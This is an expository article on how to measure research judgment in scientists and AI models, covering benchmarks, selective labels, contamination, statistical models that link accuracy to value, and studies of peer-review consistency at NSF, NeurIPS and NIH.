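# Measuring judgment about which research to pursue, in people and in AI models

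## What research judgment is and what measuring it requires

Research judgment is skill at choosing which problems, ideas or experiments to pursue before anyone knows how they will turn out. For example, a laboratory director may have ten competent proposals and money for only one. One or two might lead to results that other people build on, and most would lead to little, but the director has to choose without knowing which are which. Scientists often call this skill "research taste" or "scientific taste", and they talk as though colleagues differ in it a good deal. Finding out whether they do, and whether AI models have any of it, requires measuring the skill, which is difficult.

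### The parts of the skill

A director who picks one proposal out of ten is making a problem choice, which means deciding which question or direction to work on. Once the money is committed, the director faces a stream of smaller decisions, called experiment choice, about which experiment to run next, which odd result to chase and when to give up. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, a write-up of an early attempt to test language models, compares the first kind, strategic taste, to choosing a mountain and the second, tactical taste, to choosing the way up. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other, as when a careful experimenter spends a career on an unimportant question.

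Judging ideas also differs from proposing them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines both abilities formally, using a paper's impact I(p), the sum of its expected citations in each year after publication. Judging ability is the probability that a judge, shown a pair of papers from the same field and period, picks the one with the larger I(p). Proposing ability is the average impact of the follow-up ideas that a proposer writes after reading seed papers.

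Anyone with a citation database can estimate the judging score. The proposing score depends on the impact of ideas that nobody has carried out, so Tong and colleagues used three strong language models to compare the ideas instead, and they list the lack of experimental validation among their limitations. This difficulty is a major reason most tests of research judgment measure judging rather than proposing. The director still needs access to both skills, because even a perfect judge can't pick a good project if all the proposals are bad.

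### What scientists say about it

The best-known account of research judgment is *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), by a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming asked the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were, then, a week or so later, which important problems they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important. He judged problems by both their payoff and the chance of making progress on them. He did not count time travel, teleportation and antigravity as important, though each would guarantee a Nobel Prize, because nobody had "a reasonable attack" on them. He thought great scientists carry 10 to 20 important problems in their heads and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. Friends who worked as hard as he did, or harder, often achieved less, and he attributed this to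 misapplied effort.

Hamming answered the objection that great work is luck by pointing out that some people do it repeatedly, such as Einstein and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The reasoning is sound, but stories about famous people are weak evidence. If a hundred researchers each make five bets with even odds, about three of them will win all five by luck alone, and those three are the ones people read about. Repeated success can also come from intelligence, drive, good colleagues or a famous name, without any special skill at choosing what to research.

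Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), defines taste more broadly, as all the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious procedure. In his view talent matters, but people mostly learn taste from examples, much as a neural network does. An experiment may give an answer within hours or days, while a choice of project can take months or years to prove right or wrong. Researchers can therefore be expected to get good at choosing experiments long before they get good at choosing problems. Nanda also warns that researchers tend to feel sure of their intuitions before those intuitions are correct, and he advises them to write down their predictions and check them. If he is right, choosing experiments and choosing problems need separate scores, and a researcher's confidence is a poor measure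 of either skill.

Not everyone thinks there is a fact here to measure. In *Asking a question*, the microbiologist Roberto Kolter (2024) calls the choice of questions "deeply personal and subjective" and urges scientists to pursue the ones they love. Tong and colleagues instead draw on David Hume, who thought that when competent critics converge on a work, their shared opinion sets a standard that no one person's liking could. They treat citations as that kind of shared opinion. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because measurement requires only that some questions yield more than others, and that is true even among the questions a scientist might love.

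Research judgment used to concern mainly biographers and funding committees, but it became a practical matter when AI systems took over much of the execution of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In April 2026 Anthropic also described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. When running an experiment takes almost no human time, progress depends more on the choice of experiments, and good choices also produce more from a fixed supply of computing.

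### Four requirements for a measurement

To test whether the director picks well from piles of ten, an examiner needs an outcome label, judgments made before the outcome, enough comparable choices, and something to compare the score with.

An outcome label is the later fact that the examiner scores a judgment against. Nobody observes the value of research directly. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) treat the quality of a grant proposal as a hidden variable and note that the field has no accepted gold standard for it. Every label is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for value, such as citations, a successful replication, a benchmark result or an expert's preference. Examiners usually use expert preference when they have no better label. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The "right"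 answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, so a model's score measures its agreement with those researchers. If they share a blind spot, having the same one would raise a model's score.

The judgments also have to be made before the outcome, or at least by someone who cannot see it, because anyone can explain afterwards why the winning proposal was bound to win. Tests that use published papers have to remove the results first. In *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, a language model rewrote each abstract as an idea without findings. Some hindsight remains, because such a test includes only ideas that somebody finished and published.

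One good choice is almost no evidence of judgment, so a test needs many. The choices must also be similar enough for the label to mean the same thing in each. Citations accumulate faster in some fields, and older papers have had longer to collect them, so Tong and colleagues matched their 720,341 pairs by field and time. Expert labels are much harder to get. With 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues report an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way on each model's score, and almost every model they tested scored within that distance of guessing.

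Finally, a score should be compared with what both experienced researchers and crude rules would get. Getting 70% of choices right would be impressive if experienced researchers got 60%, but poor if always picking the better-known laboratory would get 75%. On TASTE, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, which is informative mainly because human researchers are estimated to score 77%. To guard against crude rules, Tong and colleagues built one set of pairs in which both papers have a link to the same faculty member, so that a judge could not succeed by recognising a famous name, and another set matched by topic. On both sets, their two main trained models beat the untrained versions by 8 to 12 points.

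### The missing counterfactual

Suppose a director funds one of ten proposals and it produces a decent paper. Whether that was a good choice depends on what the other nine would have produced, which is unknown because nobody carried them out. This is the most fundamental difficulty in measuring research judgment.

Statisticians call this problem "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so the judge's forecasts can be tested only on the people who were released. Scoring a forecaster only on cases with known outcomes gives a biased result, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes are known. Similarly, a research funder sees its failed projects but not the discoveries it turned away, so it can keep a spotless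 record by backing only safe projects.

Only the outcomes of funded projects can be observed, and these depend on more than the quality of the idea. Funding also brings staff, equipment and attention, which affect how a project turns out.

A few studies have followed up rejected projects. Decullier and Chapuis (2006), in *Impact of funding on biomedical research*, followed up 142 protocols that researchers had submitted to a regional committee in Lyon in 1997 and got information on 114; the committee had funded 38% of the studies. Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, did the same for 481 clinical projects from a national competition, got information on 366, and found that 185 projects had started. These studies record whether a project was started, completed and published, but they don't measure its value. The rejected projects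 that went ahead are also an unrepresentative sample, since their investigators had to manage without the grant. Many others stop. *To Apply or Not to Apply* argues that failing to win grants after years of effort often ends a line of research, and that much of the abandoned work is indistinguishable in quality from funded work.

Closed records make research judgment even harder to measure. Erosheva and colleagues recount how US federal agencies invoked exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act to keep unsuccessful applications private. *Let Unfunded Grant Applications See the Light of Day* (Buck and Marcum, 2025) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, would not share the rankings of applications to its start-up grants, even for a National Academies evaluation that Congress had ordered. Britain may do better. *Data for Metascience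 successful research projects* (2025), from the national funder UKRI, includes a project to use UKRI's own data to map the careers of funded and unfunded people and what became of their ideas.

Three methods can partly close the gap. Someone can carry out the rejected options too, which is feasible when experiments are cheap. An analyst can compare reviewers, because a lenient reviewer approves cases that a strict one would have rejected, and those cases give some evidence of what the strict reviewer is missing. Or experts can guess what would have happened, as doctors did for *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis. The expert preferences in TASTE serve much the same purpose for research proposals. Such guesses may be well informed, but using them means testing one judgment against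 another instead of against an outcome.

### Terms for reading a score

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the item labelled as having the better outcome. A judge who picks that item in 55 of 92 pairs of proposals scores about 60%, and random guessing gives 50% on average.

Language models complicate that baseline because they tend to change their answer when the two options swap places, which is called position bias. On a shuffled test, a model that always answers "A" scores about the same as one that guesses at random. Tong and colleagues therefore show each pair in both orders and give credit only if the model is right both times. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule rather than 50%, so the results aren't comparable with those from tests that show each pair once. A model that always answers "A" scores zero. One small model they tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored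 5.3%, which suggests that it strongly favours one position rather than that it prefers the worse option.

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges of the same items reach the same verdict. Raw agreement overstates how reliable judges are because some of it happens by chance. Two reviewers who each approve nine proposals in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus chance agreement, so these two reviewers get a kappa of zero. Real reviewers do only somewhat better. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing with a mean kappa of 0.17.

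Low agreement between reviewers also limits how closely anyone else's scores can match theirs. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports typical correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between grant reviewers and treats this as a ceiling for outside judges, including models. The true ceiling is higher. If reviewers' errors are independent, the scores of a judge who knew each proposal's exact quality would correlate with a single reviewer's at the square root of the correlation between reviewers. If reviewers correlate at 0.3 with each other, that judge would correlate at about 0.55 with any one of them.

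Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when the data cover only items that somebody already selected. Erosheva and colleagues show it with 2,076 NIH applications. Over the full range, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same application was 0.34. When they kept only the best-rated applications, the estimate fell to exactly zero once fewer than about 69% remained. The ratings were as noisy as before, but the remaining applications differed too little for their differences to be detected through the noise. Any study that looks only at funded projects or well-cited papers has this problem.

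Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a director is well calibrated, about 80% of the choices made at 80% confidence should come out well. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Someone who answers "50%" to every bet in a set where half succeed is perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't help anyone choose between the bets. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects both, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

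Contamination means that a model's training data contains the outcome, or traces of it. If a model trained on text from 2025 is asked which of two 2023 papers drew more citations, its training data may include dozens of later papers that praise one of them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give this kind of leakage as a main reason to distrust reports that models forecast as well as people. Even faint traces can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leakage moves a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the truth. The error shrinks to (1 − w) of its former size and the Brier score, which squares the error, to (1 − w)². For example, a leak-free forecast of 0.4 for something that did happen has a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to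 the truth, to 0.7, cuts the score to 0.09. This drop of 0.27 is three quarters of the drop that a complete leak would produce.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie found that this check gives false positives. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training cutoffs, where no leak was possible, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more information about the period close to their cutoff, and the check can't distinguish this legitimate advantage from leakage. Scoring a model only on outcomes that postdate its training removes the leak, but this is slow for research because citations take years to accumulate, and by then newer models have usually replaced the one being tested.

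## What an accuracy score is worth and how much data it needs

Some studies of research judgment report pairwise accuracy and others report a correlation. Neither measures how much more a laboratory would achieve by following the judge's choices. A simple statistical model relates all three quantities. An examiner can also use it to calculate how many pairs a test needs and how much poor labels or a narrow sample will lower a score.

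### From accuracy to correlation

Suppose that every project has a true value, that a judge gives every project a score, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Roughly, both follow bell curves and the average value rises in a straight line with the score. Now draw two projects at random. The gap between their scores and the gap between their values are also jointly normal, with mean zero and the same correlation r. The judge picks correctly when the two gaps have the same sign. The chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), a standard result that appears in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010). Both are negative equally often, so:

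pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Dunlap (1994) used this formula in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* to put correlations into everyday language. In his example, which Wuensch (2015) repeats in the statistics handout *CL*, the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

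An accuracy of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, 60% to about 0.31 and 77% to about 0.75. The difference between 60% and 77% is larger than it looks, because the share of the variation in value that a judge's scores account for is the square of the correlation, which is about 10% for the 60% judge and 56% for the 77% judge.

Accuracy depends only on which project is better, not how much better it is. The formula therefore still works when a few projects are worth far more than the rest, as long as the logarithm of value is normally distributed and r is the correlation with that logarithm.

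### From correlation to value

Payoffs from innovation seem to be very unequal. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities, in which the top tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of the returns. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) found that university patent royalties, drug profits and the returns of technology startups were closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value is normally distributed, than to the more extreme Pareto distribution.

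So let value be lognormal, with s as the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, and let a director with a large pile of proposals fund the tenth that a judge scores highest. If scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cut-off is 1.28. The gain over picking at random follows in a few steps:

1. Among projects with score x, log value has mean rsx (setting the overall mean of log value to zero) and variance s²(1 − r²). Their average value is therefore exp(rsx + s²(1 − r²)/2).
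2. The average over all projects is exp(s²/2). Dividing by it gives a relative value of exp(rsx − r²s²/2).
3. Multiplying this by the bell curve for x gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on rs instead of zero. The area above 1.28 is Φ(rs − 1.28), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. This is the funded tenth's share of all the value in the pile.
4. Random funding would capture a share of 0.10, so the gain is Φ(rs − 1.28)/0.10.

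The table gives the results. Its last column uses a method from *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) for calculating how many of the selected candidates are truly among the best.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 2 | Funded projects truly in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 53% | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 13% |
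| 60% | 0.31 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 2.98 | 5.9 | 51% |
| 100% | 1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 100% |

With s = 2, a judge who is right only 60% of the time gets two and a half times as much from a budget as random choice, even though 78% of the projects they fund are outside the true top tenth. Weak judgment is worth a lot when payoffs are this unequal. Scherer and Harhoff's range of 48% to 93% corresponds to an s of about 1.2 to 2.8, so s = 2 isn't an extreme assumption. But their data cover private returns on inventions, and the scientific value of research projects may be spread differently. Realised returns also depend on luck after the choice is made, so no judge could get near the bottom row.

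Good judgment gains less when project values are less unequal. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) assumes project values between 0.25 and 1, with low values the most common. The best tenth of those projects are worth only about 1.7 times the average, so a perfect judge choosing among them gains about as much as a 60% judge does when s = 1.

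The gains are averages, so the director may see little of them. With s = 2 and a 60% judge, the median funded project is worth only about 40% of the average project in the original pile, because a few large successes produce most of the value. Scherer and Harhoff therefore advise against condemning a technology programme for having many failures. The same advice applies to judges, since a handful of even a good judge's choices will usually look poor.

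The top-scoring projects will also fall short of their scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes this effect in AI systems that generate several changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. If a score is true value plus independent noise, the winner's expected true lead is its measured lead times the score's reliability, which is r² here. On the log scale, about a tenth of the winner's measured lead is real if the judge is 60% accurate, and a little over half if the judge is 77% accurate.

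Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that when a director funds a fixed share of proposals, scaling down the error in the director's judgments never lowers the average value of the funded projects, whatever the distribution. If the director instead funds everything above a fixed bar, more error can raise the average by shrinking the group that passes, even as the director loses more value through mistakes. In the normal model with independent errors, this happens when a director who judged without error would accept more than about 80% of proposals. Comparing two funders by the average quality of their projects is therefore fair only if both fund the same share of proposals.

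### How many pairs a test needs

Someone who guesses will sometimes score 60% by luck. To rule this out, an examiner usually sets the test so that a guesser has a 5% chance of producing a significant result in either direction, and a judge with the skill in question has an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, derives the number needed with a normal approximation. For telling 60% from 50%, the calculation is:

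n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.10]² ≈ 194 pairs

Distinguishing a judge with 55% accuracy from chance (50%) takes about 780 pairs, while distinguishing one with 77% accuracy takes only about 25. Halving the gap from chance roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. With TASTE's 92 independent pairs, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% would test as better than chance only about half the time.

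Comparing two judges is harder than comparing one judge with chance. By the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), it takes about 1,530 pairs to tell a judge who is right 55% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated. Miller recommends giving both judges the same pairs and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. If their right and wrong answers correlate at 0.5, this reduces the number needed to about 765.

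All these numbers assume independent pairs, but many tests use the same project in several pairs. Twenty projects can form 190 different pairs, and a judge who misreads one project may get any of the 19 pairs that include it wrong. If a judge orders the twenty projects at random, the score over all 190 pairs varies as much as a score over 38 independent pairs. Reusing projects still helps, because using each one only once would give just ten pairs, but an examiner who treats the 190 pairs as independent will be far too confident in the score.

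Miller found the same problem in ordinary tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test provides about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't add independent questions either, according to the documentation of clustered errors in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models' scores.

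The library also corrects for testing many models at once, which matters when a study reports its best performer. If twenty models all guess, there is about a 40% chance that at least one scores significantly above 50%.

### Noisy labels and narrow samples

Wrong labels lower even a perfect judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the better of two projects with probability a, the label is correct with probability c, and their errors are independent. The judge and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is ac + (1 − a)(1 − c). If 80% of the labels are right, a perfect judge scores 80%, and a judge whose true accuracy is 70% scores 62%.

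The same thing happens when a reviewer's rating serves as the label. The meta-analysis of journal reviewing that *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* cites gives a mean reliability of 0.34, which is roughly the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper. One reviewer's rating then correlates with true quality at √0.34, or 0.58, again assuming independent errors. The accuracy formula then gives these results:

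- A second reviewer agrees with the label on 61% of pairs.
- A perfect judge scores 70%.
- A judge whose true accuracy is 77% scores 64%.
- A judge whose true accuracy is 60% scores 56%.

A model that scores 64% on such a test may thus be an excellent judge. Averaging the ratings of several reviewers raises a perfect judge's score to about 78% with three reviewers and 87% with ten. These figures use the Spearman-Brown formula, which Bartoš and Martinková also use and which gives the mean of J ratings a reliability of 0.34J/(0.34J + 0.66).

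Range restriction lowers scores too. Suppose outcomes exist only for the tenth of projects that the judge scored highest, because the director funded only those. Their scores have a standard deviation only 0.41 times that of the whole pile. If u is this ratio, the correlation among funded projects is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Among funded projects alone, a correlation of 0.75 falls to 0.42, and one of 0.31 falls to 0.13. The judge who was right on 60% of random pairs is right on only about 54% of pairs of funded projects. Distinguishing this accuracy from guessing takes about 1,200 pairs instead of 194.

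Agreement between NIH reviewers fell in the same way when only the best-rated applications were included. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, found the same decline in a smaller set of 72 biomedical applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a summary of seven earlier studies, in which reliability ranged from 0.00 to 0.50. Several of those studies included only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and analyses of the full range gave higher values. Low agreement about funded proposals is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad.

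### Where the normal model fails

Test builders often keep only pairs with a clear winner, to get cleaner labels. TASTE, for example, uses only pairs that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Such pairs are easier to judge than random ones. Under the normal model, a judge who gets 60% on random pairs gets about 69% on the third of pairs with the widest gaps in value. Putting 69% into the formula gives a correlation of 0.56 when the true one is 0.31, so any correlation converted from a score on selected pairs may be much too high.

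Reviewers' errors can also be correlated. Suppose that half of what reviewers have in common is a shared prejudice, such as a liking for fashionable methods, and only half is a sense of quality. Averaging more reviewers removes their individual noise but leaves the prejudice, so a perfect judge of quality can't score above 75%, however many reviewers the examiner averages. A model that has learned both the prejudice and the sense of quality can score up to 100%. Agreement between reviewers can't reveal this problem, so Bartoš and Martinková treat the error rates they calculate from agreement as lower bounds.

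The gain formula fails most seriously for rare, very large successes. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* finds that innovation values look lognormal overall but have fatter tails, so the biggest successes are more common than a lognormal predicts. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports that a sample of about 800 valuable patents fits a lognormal, but that the values of new drugs fit a power law so extreme that the mean is infinite. The formula is meaningless in that case because there is no finite average to compare with.

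Even without fat tails, an ordinary test can miss much of the value. With s = 2, the best 1% of projects hold about 37% of the total value, and a random sample of 100 projects has a 37% chance of including none of them. Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair the same weight. A judge might be right on 60% of ordinary pairs but always reject a project from the top 1%, perhaps because such projects look strange. Only about 2% of random pairs include one, so this judge would still score about 59% while rejecting more than a third of the total value.

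## Peer review as a test of judgment

Peer review has produced the largest record of research judgment. Grant reviewers score proposals before anyone does the work, so their scores can later be compared with the results. Researchers have used these records to check whether reviewers agree with each other and whether the work they prefer turns out better. More recently, researchers have trained AI models to predict reviewers' verdicts.

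Reviewing a grant proposal tests research judgment more directly than reviewing a paper, because a paper's reviewers can already see the results. Experiments on paper review are still informative, since reviewers who can't agree on which finished papers are good are unlikely to agree on which proposals will lead to good work.

### Reviewing the same work twice

In 1981 Cole, Cole and Simon reported an experiment on 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), half of which it had funded. Stevan Harnad describes the design in a 1985 critique. The team sent the proposals, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, to new reviewers, usually three or four per proposal. They then ranked each field's proposals twice, once by the original reviewers' average ratings and once by the new reviewers'. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking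 and the bottom half of the other. If the ratings had been random, half of the proposals would have been. The team concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on its merits and its author and about half on luck in the choice of reviewers.

Harnad objected that the two sets of average ratings had a respectable correlation, 0.60 to 0.66, and that counting "reversals" only dramatises it without adding information. The arithmetic supports him. The formula that converts a correlation into pairwise accuracy also gives the chance that two correlated scores fall on the same side of their medians. At a correlation of 0.63, 28% of proposals would be in the top half of one set of ratings and the bottom half of the other. Harnad also noted that NSF officials read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, so a changed ranking isn't necessarily a changed decision. He recommended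 using more reviewers, but even with ten per proposal, about a fifth of proposals would still switch halves.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has run the experiment twice using actual accept-or-reject decisions. In 2014 its programme chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed both reviews. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so each rejected about half of what the other had accepted. The two chairs had guessed beforehand that 25% and 20% of decisions would differ, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was about 30%. Although these guesses were close, the small overlap in accepted papers still surprised the field.

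*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the test on 882 papers in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. Neither committee knew that a paper had a duplicate. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77% expected if both had decided at random. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

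| Experiment | Submissions | Split verdicts | Splits expected at random | Correlation of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grants, 1981 | 150 | 25% | 50% | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 25.9% | 37.5% | 0.55 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.59 |

A correlation of almost 0.6 and a process that would replace half of its choices on a second run are the same result, although the correlation sounds much better. If two committees' scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.59 and each accepts the top 23% of papers, each will reject about half of the other's choices. Many of the split decisions were also near-ties. The senior reviewers who recommended decisions in 2021 marked which papers could go either way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those papers as agreements, the share of papers with split decisions fell from 23% to 16%.

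The committees agreed least about the top papers, a small group that may hold much of the total value. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers that one committee chose for talks or special mention, about 3% of submissions, the other committee would have rejected 89% of them. The normal model predicts about 75%. That gap could be chance, because the committees chose only 29 and 25 such papers, with three in common, but the model also predicts the least agreement at the top.

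Repeating reviews takes a lot of work. *The Review Lottery* (2026) instead uses ordinary reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025 to estimate the noise. Its simulation of two committees with three reviewers each reproduces the disagreement observed at NeurIPS in 2021, which suggests that conferences could track their consistency without reviewing any paper twice.

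### How reliable one reviewer is

Averaging several reviewers' scores hides how much individual reviewers differ. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlations in the table imply that two single reviewers of the same submission correlate at about 0.3 in all three experiments. This is close to the 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues found for NIH applications. If reviewers' errors are independent, one reviewer would agree with the consensus of a very large panel on about 68% of random pairs of submissions, and a committee of three would agree on about 77%.

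Cortes and Lawrence give a more favourable estimate. They fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they attributed half of the variation to opinions that one reviewer doesn't share with the others. This implies that two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlate at 0.5. If so, the average scores of three reviewers on each committee should correlate at 0.75 between committees, but the experiment found only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the papers and influence each other, so the model's estimate of a paper's quality includes the committee's shared opinion.

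Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Slides by two members of the team, Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so discussion produced a consensus in each panel, but the panels agreed with one another no more than by chance.

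These numbers come from a very narrow range of applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all of them, some immediately and the rest after revision. A range this narrow could by itself produce agreement this low, so NIH reviewers may still be able to recognise a weak proposal. But the experiment suggests that they can't rank good ones consistently, which an agency has to do when it can fund only the best tenth.

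Some studies find that peer review is reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (2018) cites studies that put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.19 to 0.23, but also one that found 0.80. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* reports very high agreement on European fellowship and training grants, both before and after reviewers discussed them.

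It would help to know which reviewers to trust. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise were associated with agreement in 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Several associations were statistically significant, but most were small.

Even authors have trouble ranking their own papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that in a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time. Under the normal model, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is not much higher than between two anonymous reviewers, considering how well co-authors know the work. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance, with the median author giving their paper a 70% chance when about 26% of papers got in.

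### Whether higher scores predict better results

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both pick the papers with the most references. Finding out whether reviewers choose well requires comparing their scores with what later happened to the papers.

Li and Agha (2015) compared reviewers' scores with later citations for 137,215 NIH research grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst) and mostly funds applications in order of score. Li and Agha looked only at funded grants, so that the effect of receiving money wouldn't distort the comparison. A score 10 points worse was associated with 19% fewer citations to the resulting papers. Reviewers might have been rewarding famous applicants, so they also compared grants in the same field and year whose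 applicants had similar publication records, grant histories and institutions. The difference was still 15%. A score 10 points worse was also associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year, a larger difference than for citations overall.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better (lower is better), because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants in the more-cited half had an average score of 9.2, and those in the less-cited half 9.9. When one grant was picked at random from each half, the more-cited one had the better score 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect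 score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

The two findings are compatible. Li and Agha measured how much average citations change with the score, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score predicts an individual grant's citations. Citations vary so much between grants that a 15% change in the average is almost impossible to see when comparing two of them. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant led to 116 citations, the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574.

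Range restriction explains another part of the apparent conflict. An accuracy of 54% on pairs from opposite halves implies a correlation of about 0.09 among the best-scoring fifth of applications. Correcting for the narrow range, with the formula used earlier for funded projects, raises the correlation to about 0.19 over all applications, or 56% accuracy on random pairs. The correction assumes that the trend among funded grants continues among unfunded ones, which nobody can check.

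Fang and colleagues proposed that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency then award grants within this group by lottery or according to its own priorities. Suppose the NIH can fund a tenth of all applications. If it drew lots among the best fifth instead of funding the best tenth, the average percentile score of a funded grant would worsen from about 5 to about 10. Li and Agha's estimate of 1.6% fewer citations per point suggests that the funded grants would then produce roughly 8% fewer citations. The loss could be greater, because Li and Agha found that scores were most informative among the very best applications. Whether a lottery would save enough of reviewers' time to justify this loss depends on how much of that time they spend separating good applications from slightly better ones.

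A grant score also reflects more than the choice of problem. NIH reviewers assess the applicant's skill, the methods and the institution, as well as the significance of the question. Even after Li and Agha's adjustments, a good score may predict citations because reviewers recognised a team that would carry out the work well.

Reviews of papers show a similar pattern. Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 NeurIPS submissions had been cited seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

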